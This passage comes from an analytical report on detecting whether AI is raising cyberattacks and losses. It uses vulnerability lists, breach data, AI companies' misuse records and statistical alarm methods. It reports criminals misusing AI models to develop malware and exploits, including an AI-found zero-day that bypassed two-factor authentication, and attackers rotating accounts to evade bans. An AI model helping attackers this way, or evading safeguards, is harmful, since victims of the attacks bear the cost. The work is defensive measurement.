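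A change in CISA's decisions could have the same effect on its list as a change in attacks. In 2026 CISA directed federal agencies to prioritise patches by risk (BOD 26-04) and added a column to its list for flaws that require a forensic investigation. These changes may not have made CISA quicker to list flaws, and no published analysis shows that they did. But CISA could list many more flaws than it does. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of them were on CISA's list when VulnCheck published its report.

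CISA added 146 flaws to its list in that half-year, about 30% as many as the 495 VulnCheck added to its own. If that proportion rose to 43%, CISA's additions would rise by about 45% even if attackers exploited no more flaws than before. Other organisations' lists can help test this explanation, provided those organisations did not change their methods at the same time.

### Do other lists show the same rise?

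VulnCheck's 495 additions were 10% more than in the previous half-year, while CVEs rose 45%. Its 2025 total of 884 implies about 434 additions in the first half of 2025, so the year-on-year rise was about 14%, close to CISA's 11%. The rise from 434 to 495 is 2.0 standard errors if additions are independent, which is barely significant, and even modest overdispersion would make it insignificant.

How flaws are catalogued affects VulnCheck's list too. A third of the additions were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and most of those were in plug-ins for WordPress. Since 2024, security firms that specialise in WordPress have assigned many more CVE numbers to plug-in flaws. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495.

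VulnCheck also divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number of new CVEs. This ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A falling ratio is evidence that the average new CVE is less likely to be exploited, but the number of exploited flaws can still rise. For example, if attackers exploit 500 flaws out of 20,000 in one period and 700 out of 50,000 in the next, the ratio falls from 2.5% to 1.4% while the number of exploited flaws rises by 40%.

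In November, Cornelißen reported that VulnCheck considered the exploited share stable at about 1.4%. If this is the same ratio, it implies about 1,400 newly exploited flaws by the middle of the month, compared with 884 in all of 2025. A stable share would mean exploitation had grown about as fast as disclosure since the summer. The estimate is rough because the percentage is rounded, but it gives some support to the rise in CISA's list.

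Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, reports a larger increase in an earlier period. It covers disclosures and exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The monthly rate therefore rose 67%. The increase is about 4.1 standard errors if the cases are independent, and would no longer be significant if the overdispersion factor were above about 4.5.

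The rise in exploited flaws occurred entirely among those that Google rated High Risk. These rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 and 66 flaws with other ratings, or 8.25 per month in both periods.

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
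|---|---|---|
| Rated High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Other ratings | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |

Attackers may have concentrated on the most useful flaws, or had more of them to choose from. Google's count of newly disclosed High Risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google attributed the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors disclosing many flaws at once. Analysts might also have begun to rate exploited flaws higher, which could explain a shift between the first two rows of the table but not the increase in the total.

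Google also separated zero-days from "n-days", flaws that attackers exploit after disclosure. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while n-days rose from roughly three to seven. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports 22 zero-days in August. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4, so that month accounts for about half of the increase in zero-days. Google's yearly zero-day counts also show no steady trend, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*.

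The study has only one year of data from before 2026, so it can't show whether exploitation was already rising. Its counts also depend on what Google and others detect. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its tracking may miss some zero-days and that the numbers may change as researchers discover past incidents.

### Is AI the reason?

Google concluded that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. VulnCheck concluded that the effect of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest" and that claims about it were overhyped. The two conclusions rest mainly on different measurements, although they seem to conflict.

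To identify flaws discovered by AI, VulnCheck combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with its own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, compared with VulnCheck's overall ratio of 1.4%. VulnCheck found no sign that attackers prefer the flaws AI discovers.

With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison is also uneven because the 1.4% includes old vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited in 2026, and about 30% of the exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in that half-year. Attackers may well exploit AI-discovered flaws more often than other new ones, though this comparison is also inexact because many of the AI-discovered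 flaws had been public for longer than 31 days.

That would fit with Google's finding that half of the flaws AI probably discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's computer remotely. The share was 26% for other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers direct AI agents at important software, so the difference doesn't show that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws.

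Neither result shows how often attackers used AI. If a criminal uses a model to write an exploit for a flaw that a human discovered, the case doesn't count towards VulnCheck's 1.3%. It does count towards Google's 141, but so does an attack without AI. Google's researchers wrote only that it is "possible" that n-days grew because AI makes it easier for attackers to analyse patches and demonstration code. The increase fits this explanation, but the study doesn't report in how many of the 141 cases attackers used AI. The evidence that exploitation increased is much stronger than the evidence for Google's explanation.

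AI could also increase exploitation without attackers using it. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote access software from BeyondTrust. After the flaw was publicly disclosed in February 2026, one group of attackers exploited it within four days and five more groups did so within a week. Google described cases like this as an early indicator, not an established trend. If such cases become common, AI used by defenders will add to the lists of exploited vulnerabilities.

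## How can AI be told apart from changes in exposure, defence and reporting?

The rise in exploited vulnerabilities since August 2026 is probably real, but attackers' use of AI is only one possible cause. Firms may also have exposed more systems to attack, patched them more slowly or reported a larger share of attacks. The direct evidence that attackers use AI is good, but it is much harder to show how many attacks would have failed or never started without it.

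### Choosing a denominator

Suppose an insurer records 40% more incidents in a year when the number of firms it insures grows by 25%. Incidents per firm rise by only 12%, since 1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12.

The result also depends on how the analyst measures exposure. If each firm added 15% more computers and online accounts during the year, the total number of these systems grew by about 44%, so incidents per system fell by about 3%. The rate per firm is more useful for setting premiums, while the rate per system comes closer to measuring attackers' success. AI can also increase exposure, for example when firms install AI agents that criminals can attack. This could raise incidents per firm, but it isn't offensive uplift, because attackers can exploit those agents without using AI themselves.

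Exposure data are often poor, so Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) borrow ideas from epidemiology in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. Each estimate has an uncertainty factor u, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u. The method gives no answer if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

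The insurer's comparison uses four numbers, the counts of incidents and firms in each of two years. If each has an uncertainty factor of 1.1 and the errors are independent, the change in incidents per firm has a factor of 1.1², or 1.21. The 95% range for the 12% rise then runs from a 7% fall to a 36% rise. Mengesha and colleagues treat changes of less than about 5% as flat. By that rule, there is a 74% chance that incidents per firm rose, a 5% chance that they fell and a 21% chance that they stayed flat. An insurer knows its number of policies to well within a factor of 1.1, but an estimate of the number of computers in a country could easily be less accurate than that.

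Exposure can change greatly even when the number of firms does not. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes scans of a roughly constant number of organisations for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The scans found 296 million instances of these flaws in 2024 and 527 million in 2025. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, so the number still open rose by a factor of 2.3, from about 80 million to 184 million.

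Over roughly the same period, the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from 20% to 31%. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But attackers with no new abilities would also have found more than twice as many open flaws. Some of the growth in the count of open flaws could come from firms scanning more of their computers, so the true increase in exposure may be smaller. The press release also says the data predate the latest frontier models.

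### Defence, reporting and the mix of victims

Exposure is only one factor in the earlier formula for reported losses. For changes in the number of incidents, an analyst can shorten that formula to a product of ratios, where 1 means no change:

recorded incidents = exposure × offensive uplift × defence × reporting

In the insurer's example, recorded incidents rose by a factor of 1.40 and exposure by 1.25, so the other three factors multiply to 1.12. The table shows the uplift this implies under different assumptions.

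| Effect of defence alone on incidents | Change in the share reported | Implied offensive uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12% |
| 20% fewer incidents | None | 40% |
| 20% fewer incidents | 15% higher | 22% |
| None | 15% higher | −3% |
| 10% more incidents, from slower patching | None | 2% |

Better defence can hide a large uplift from AI, and slower patching can increase losses in a way that looks like uplift. For example, in Verizon's data ransomware grew from 44% to 48% of breaches, but 69% of victims refused to pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Victims with better backups can refuse to pay even if attackers have become better at breaking in, so an analyst who measured uplift by ransom income would miss the attackers' improvement.

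A change in the mix of victims can similarly hide a rise in severity. In this invented example, every kind of incident becomes 20% more expensive, but attackers also shift towards small firms.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 100 incidents, $5 million each | 100 incidents, $6 million each |
| Small firms | 100 incidents, $100,000 each | 400 incidents, $120,000 each |
| Average loss | $2.55 million | $1.30 million |

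The average loss falls by almost half. Epidemiologists solve this problem with standardisation, which applies the figures for both years to the same mix of cases. If half the victims are large firms in both years, the average rises from $2.55 million to $3.06 million, the correct 20% increase. But standardisation also removes the shift towards small firms, which could itself be an effect of AI, so analysts should also publish the number of incidents by size of firm.

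Changes in how researchers collect and classify incidents are harder to adjust for. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but a third of that fall came from adding a category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone during a live exchange such as a phone call. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%. Verizon's record total of more than 22,000 breaches is also weak evidence of growth, because the company had recruited more contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware groups.

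### What attackers use AI for

Some of the best direct evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what their users ask for. For Verizon's report, Anthropic analysed 793 threat actors who had used its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

The median actor sought AI help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought it for 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were familiar. The median observation involved a technique that 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools already used, and fewer than 2.5% involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up attacks that defenders already know how to detect. If so, AI's effect would appear in loss data as more incidents of the usual kinds, which are the hardest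 to attribute to AI.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's data more fully, covering 832 banned accounts up to March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network).

The share of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. If the accounts were evenly split between the halves, the rise is almost seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. A change in which accounts were selected could plausibly explain it. Anthropic included only the banned accounts it had enough detail about, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

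The risk score also doesn't measure harm, because it adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. A user who builds working malware can therefore receive a substantial score even if there is no known victim.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case where AI seems to have helped criminals discover a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Their program used the flaw to bypass two-factor authentication, but it worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the campaign before it began.

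Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The flaw was also a kind that language models are good at finding. The software's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Ordinary testing tools tend to miss such flaws because they don't cause a crash.

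This case is strong evidence that AI can contribute to a serious attack, but it may have added nothing to losses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents still lists the case, as *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), so a count of such entries can rise without any increase in damage.

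Clues in the code are also an unreliable way to measure trends in AI use. Criminals who delete the comments leave less evidence. Others may use AI only to tidy up an exploit they wrote themselves, which leaves the same clues even though AI helped much less.

### Why a count of AI users doesn't measure uplift

Many attackers who use AI would have attacked anyway. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025, according to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). If existing criminals started using AI and the share of attacks by such adversaries rose from 20% to 38% in a year, the number of those attacks would rise by 90% even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

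A withdrawn paper on ransomware shows how much a loose definition can inflate the count of AI-related attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to groups that used AI. The paper was a joint project of the MIT Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security.

The 2,272 attacks are all those by eight groups that the paper labelled as AI users, including 815 by LockBit, the largest. This definition would count all of a group's attacks as AI attacks even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

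The denominator, 2,811, is wrong too. It equals the total number of 2024 attacks by ten leading groups in another of the paper's tables, so the 80.83% seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks. That table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

In the same table, attacks by the supposed AI users barely grew. The eight groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, because a large rise at RansomHub offset large falls at LockBit and ALPHV. Even if the labels were right, these figures would not show that AI had increased the number of attacks.

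The claim became stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary said that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) then reported that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

Security researchers objected that the paper gave no evidence for its labels. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the claim about their use of AI untrue. The paper even gives WannaCry, from 2017, as an example of AI-powered malware. MIT removed the paper from its website, and Siegel said he and his colleagues were preparing an updated version. He said its main points were the growing use of AI in ransomware and the need for a way to measure it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that critics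 saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which helped fund the work.

Even a correct figure of 80% would not measure uplift. Let p be the share of attacks that involve AI, and suppose that AI users carry out r times as many successful attacks as they would without it. The share of all attacks that would not have happened without AI is then

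p × (1 − 1/r)

When attackers use AI in 80% of attacks (p = 80%), 40% of all attacks happen because of AI if it doubles its users' output (r = 2), but only 7% do if it raises their output by a tenth (r = 1.1). If AI only saves them time that they spend on something else, r is 1 and no attacks happen because of it. Chat logs and forensic clues can help estimate p, but estimating r requires a comparison with attacks made without AI.

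### Accidents as a comparison group

Analysts have to look for incidents, firms or dates that AI should affect less, because they can't randomly give AI to some criminals and not others.

Accidental incidents, such as lost laptops and misdirected emails, are one option. Offensive uplift shouldn't affect them, but growth in the number of firms or a new reporting law should affect both accidents and attacks. The estimate is

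uplift = (malicious after / malicious before) / (accidental after / accidental before)

If malicious incidents rise by 60% and accidental ones by 25%, malicious incidents have risen by 28% relative to accidental ones (1.60 / 1.25 = 1.28). Attributing that 28% to AI assumes that both would have grown at the same rate without it. Hacks in the United States were already growing faster than other kinds of breach before 2017, so an analyst would first have to remove that older trend.

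AI can also cause accidents. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. In its data on leaks, unapproved use of AI had become the third most common non-malicious action by employees. If such leaks make accidental incidents more common, this method will underestimate offensive uplift.

The database must also collect accidents and attacks consistently. Between Verizon's 2025 and 2026 reports, breaches caused by errors fell from 12% to 8% of the total, while system intrusions, the category that includes most ransomware, rose from 53% to 61%. The formula would give a 73% uplift from these figures. But Verizon had just expanded its collection of data on extortion campaigns, which contain attacks and no accidents, and this expansion could account for much of the change.

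A comparison group also makes the estimate less precise, because chance affects both series. With 214 independent malicious breaches a year, the smallest detectable rise is 29%. Comparing them with 214 accidental breaches a year increases that minimum to about 47%.

### Attacks that AI helps more

Another approach is to compare types of attack that get a lot of help from AI with those that get little. Anthropic's data give a rough idea of where attackers use AI. Among the AI-assisted techniques for breaking into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities.

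Phishing started 16% of breaches in both of Verizon's last two reports, while the share started by exploited vulnerabilities rose by more than half. If heavy use of AI were enough to increase breaches, phishing should have grown most. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced criminals write better English without making their emails more successful, or that the extra success may be in fraud against individuals, which Verizon's data don't cover.

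This is moderately good evidence against a large effect of AI on phishing of organisations up to October 2025, when the data end. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because how often attackers use a tool doesn't show how much it helps them. A model might save an attacker a few minutes on each of a thousand phishing emails, but also make possible a single exploit that the attacker could not have written without it.

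Attackers can also switch methods. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with stolen passwords and 100 with exploits, and AI then makes exploits so convenient that 30 of the password attacks become exploit attacks. There are now 70 password attacks and 130 exploit attacks. The ratio of exploit attacks to password attacks has risen by 86%, but the total is still 200.

Techniques that rarely appear in Anthropic's data, such as attacks on cloud infrastructure, are a flawed comparison group because many of them occur late in an intrusion. If AI helps more criminals reach that stage, these techniques will also become more common.

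### Breaks at model releases

An analyst can test whether incidents jump soon after a new AI model is released. This works best if attackers adopt the model quickly and nothing else changes at the same time. If AI eventually raises attacks by 50%, but adoption grows steadily over a year, the average rise in the first six months is only 12.5%. An analyst could not reliably detect a change that small in any of the yearly counts examined earlier.

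When models are released often, a jump in the data can easily follow a release by chance. If there were 12 important releases in a year, evenly spaced, and the analyst accepted any jump in the two weeks after one, 46% of the year would qualify. The analyst should therefore choose one release in advance and run the same test on dates when no model was released. State breach records, for example, jumped in early 2020, long before AI could have been responsible.

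AI's effect is also hard to separate from changes in defence because AI can itself change defence. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and defenders received it first through Project Glasswing, so its first direct effect should have been on defence. Any increase in attacks could have come later, through other models or criminals studying the new patches.

### When defenders have AI too

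Poorly defended firms should suffer more from AI than well-defended ones, so one way to look for AI's effect is to compare the two. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws. The increase favours the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker probably finds flaws that the defender has missed, but it favours the defender when investment is high, because the defender can eventually find them all. Murphy and Stone add that many firms won't invest more until after an attack, so they may not benefit even if AI makes good defence cheaper.

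An insurer could test this by grouping clients according to how quickly they installed patches before capable AI models appeared. It would have to keep each client in its original group. Firms often spend much more on security after an attack, so regrouping them every year would move recent victims into the well-defended group.

The comparison fails if AI helps defenders at the same time. In an invented example, poorly defended firms start with 10 incidents per 1,000 firms and well-defended firms with 5.

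| What changes | Poorly defended | Well defended | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0% |
| Only well-defended firms gain from AI | 10 | 4 | 25% |
| AI doubles successful attacks on both groups | 20 | 10 | 0% |

The gap between the groups widens in the second row even though attackers have gained nothing. In the last row, attackers have gained a great deal, but the relative gap hasn't changed.

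Defenders' AI affects the other comparisons too. Better email filters could cancel out better phishing, and a tool that catches misdirected emails would reduce accidents. Loss data can then show the net effect of AI on both sides, which insurers need to set prices, but not how much more dangerous attackers would be against firms whose defences had not improved.

Account bans might offer a better test. When Anthropic bans a user, one attacker loses access to a model on a known date, while defenders keep their tools. If investigators could link banned accounts to real attacks, they could check whether those attackers became less active than similar ones who kept their access. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers use automated registration and rotate accounts to regain access to AI models. A small drop in attacks after a ban could therefore mean that AI had added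 little or that the attacker had quickly opened a new account.

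## Could these signals give early warning of AI cyber capability?

Records of attacks and losses can show a large rise within months, but tests of AI models usually reveal the capability behind it sooner. Defenders need that extra time to find and fix flaws. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) asked experts and forecasters about giving defenders a new model four months before everyone else, and several questioned whether that would be long enough.

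### What forecasts imply for losses

Murray and colleagues forecast AI's effect on nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The nine also include stolen credentials, ransomware and sabotage of power grids. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts their method among the few foundations for modelling risks from AI.

For each kind of attack, they estimated the yearly damage without AI, mostly from records made before criminals widely used AI. They divided the attack into steps, such as breaking in, running malicious code and spreading to other computers. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Experts then estimated the same numbers for attackers who had an AI model that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty.

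Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary by SaferAI, the organisation behind the forecast. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

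The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware attacks on small firms. The last two rows come from multiplying the others.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
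| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Total cost per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With the best AI of late 2025, attempts rise by 29% and the total cost by a factor of 2.5. With AI that solves every test problem, attempts rise by a factor of 2.2 and the total cost by a factor of 5.7. These multipliers are rough because they come from multiplying the most likely values, which ignores how uncertain each value is. In the full simulation for late-2025 AI, the middle 90% of yearly totals ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

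The multipliers may also be too low. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total cost, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the forecast damage fell with late-2025 AI. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages even where they predicted little change. The forecast decline is therefore weak evidence that AI would make these attackers less dangerous.

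Halstead and Righetti studied a rarer danger, worms that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya caused about $10 billion. Their WannaCry estimate is well below the more than $4 billion given earlier. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Without these limits, the damage could plausibly have reached about $100 billion.

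The hardest part of making such a worm is developing what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit. It works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. In each round of their survey, they asked 17 to 21 people to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months, and that anyone could download the AI model and use it without safeguards. Under these assumptions, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold.

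### Would the forecast changes be visible?

Early warning depends mainly on which attacks the databases record. No loss database counts attempts, so a 29% rise in attempts would not show up unless it led to more successful attacks. Successful attacks on small firms are forecast to rise 2.2-fold with late-2025 AI. The test could easily detect that rise in a complete record, which would have 128 attacks in the baseline year. If only one attack in ten reached the database, the baseline would be about 13 attacks, and the rise would be slightly too small for the test to detect reliably.

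| What the analyst measures | Forecast with late-2025 AI | Forecast with AI that solves every test problem | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all recorded | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold | 1.4-fold if independent, 1.8-fold if overdispersed |
| Successful attacks, one in ten recorded | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold | 2.4-fold if independent, 4.1-fold if overdispersed |
| Total cost in a year | 2.5-fold | 5.7-fold | About 19-fold with a tail index of 0.7 |

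The analyst must also separate these attacks from all others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $154 million from ransomware attacks on small firms would add 0.03% to that. Losses reported to the FBI were smaller, at $16.6 billion in 2024, but still far too large for the increase to stand out.

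Worms are even harder to track through losses. An analyst would need about seven $10 billion worms in the baseline period to detect a tripling in their rate. If such a worm occurred once a decade, detection would take more than 70 years.

### How much capability grows while the data arrive

AI capability can increase greatly during a reporting delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. If the trend continues, task length grows by a factor of

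2^(delay in months / 3.6)

which is 1.8 after three months, 3.2 after six and about 10 after twelve. A warning based on attacks from a year ago would therefore describe models that could complete tasks only a tenth as long as current ones.

AI models have also improved rapidly on hacking tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. Puzzles leave out much of a real attack, so Anterola and colleagues prefer a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They consider it the best public substitute for evidence about real attacks, though it doesn't directly measure criminals' success.

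Progress can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, which ended before Mythos, the median expert expected AI to make elite exploits widely achievable in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

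A tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times the harm. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI have a 60% chance of breaking in and a 50% chance of then running their code. If AI made both steps certain, the overall chance of success would rise about 3.3-fold, from 6.4% to 21%. If AI made every step certain, it would rise about 16-fold, to 100%. After that, damage could grow only through more attacks or costlier ones, which depend on how many criminals want to attack and how much victims have to lose.

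Harm can also grow faster than task length. A model that falls just short of writing an elite exploit adds little to the risk of worms, but a slightly better one that succeeds could add billions of dollars in expected damage. Neither kind of change follows a 3.6-month doubling time, so extending METR's trend line into a forecast of losses would be a mistake.

### A monthly alarm

Comparing one year with the next delays detection if attacks rise sharply in February. A cumulative-sum test reduces this delay by checking the data every month. It keeps a running total that grows when counts are unusually high, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

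Suppose a source normally records 20 incidents a month, and the analyst wants to detect a 50% rise, to 30. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, each month's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the count is at the higher rate than at the normal rate:

score = count × ln(1.5) − 20 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.405 × count − 10

A month with 20 incidents scores −1.9, and a month with 30 scores 2.2. The analyst adds each score to the running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Otherwise, several quiet years would build up a large negative total and delay the alarm.

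| Month | Incidents | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 34 | 3.8 | 6.9 |

With a threshold of 4.8, the alarm comes in month 4. Three high counts in a row triggered it, though no single month was extraordinary. This threshold guarantees an average of at least e^4.8 months (about ten years) between false alarms, and the actual average is several times longer.

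After a real 50% rise, the total grows by about 2.16 a month and reaches 4.8 in roughly two months. The average wait is closer to three months because the analyst sees each count only at the end of the month. To detect a 20% rise, the analyst would replace 1.5 with 1.2 in the formula. The total would then grow by only 0.38 a month, and the alarm would take about thirteen months.

The analyst has to choose in advance the size of rise the test is designed to detect. A test designed for a 50% rise would take about a year and a half on average to flag a 20% rise, because the average score would be slightly negative and the alarm would depend on a chance run of high counts.

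Overdispersion makes all these waits longer. A simple correction for an overdispersion factor of 3.5 is to divide each score by 3.5. This extends the wait to about eight months for a 50% rise and almost four years for a 20% rise. Without the correction, the test for a 50% rise would raise a false alarm about every two years.

Reporting delays also slow the alarm, even for independent incidents. If breaches rose by 50% and victims reported them as slowly as in California in late 2021, the number of new reports would climb only gradually, and the running total would take most of a year to reach 4.8.

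CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is well suited to this test because it grew by an average of 21.4 entries a month from January to October 2025. A test for a 50% rise over that average would have raised an alarm by the end of September 2026, or by the end of October after correcting for the measured overdispersion. If the baseline had instead assumed that the list would keep growing by 30% a year, the corrected test would probably have raised no alarm by November 27.

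Even the September alarm would have come more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and warned about its hacking ability. Defenders would also have learned from it only that the list was growing unusually fast, not whether attackers were using AI.

### Which signals come first?

The table ranks the signals from most to least useful as an early warning. The order is a judgement that weighs how early each signal arrives against its statistical power. The power figures are the smallest detectable rises from earlier sections, except for claims per policy, where the figure assumes 100 independent claims in the baseline period.

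| Signal | When it appears | Power | Common causes of false alarms | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Often before release | High for capability, none for harm | Abilities that attackers don't use | Direct |
| AI companies' records of misuse | During or soon after the misuse | Hundreds of accounts, but few known victims | Better detection of misuse | Direct |
| Lists of exploited vulnerabilities | Days to months after the first attack | 28% to 42% over eleven months | Changes in listing policy, several flaws in one product | Weak |
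| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | One month or more after publication | 30% to 60% between half-years | Better detection of attacks | Moderate |
| Brokers' and response firms' counts | Within weeks | About 170% between two fortnights | Publicity, shared suppliers | Weak |
| Claims per policy | Several months | About 44% | Lawsuits, changes in the mix of clients | Weak |
| Breach databases | Six months to several years | 29% to 57% between years | New laws, changes in reporting speed | Weak |
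| Total losses | A year or more | About 19-fold between years | One enormous loss | Very weak |

Tests of AI models rank first because developers can run them before attackers get access. The most informative tests are human uplift studies, like the one RAND researchers Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The link to AI is clearer in these studies than in any loss record.

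Lists of exploited vulnerabilities are the best signal from actual attacks. They are public and update quickly, and 20 or more new entries a month is enough to detect a moderately large rise. Brokers' counts can arrive even sooner, but a two-week jump can reflect a single compromised supplier. Claims per policy have a better denominator than either, though few insurers publish them more than twice a year.

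The best signal also depends on who needs the warning. An insurer setting next year's prices can wait for several months of claims, because it needs to know what attacks cost, whatever caused them. A government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards would have to act before criminals used the model widely, so it couldn't rely on claims.

### A framework that can decline to answer

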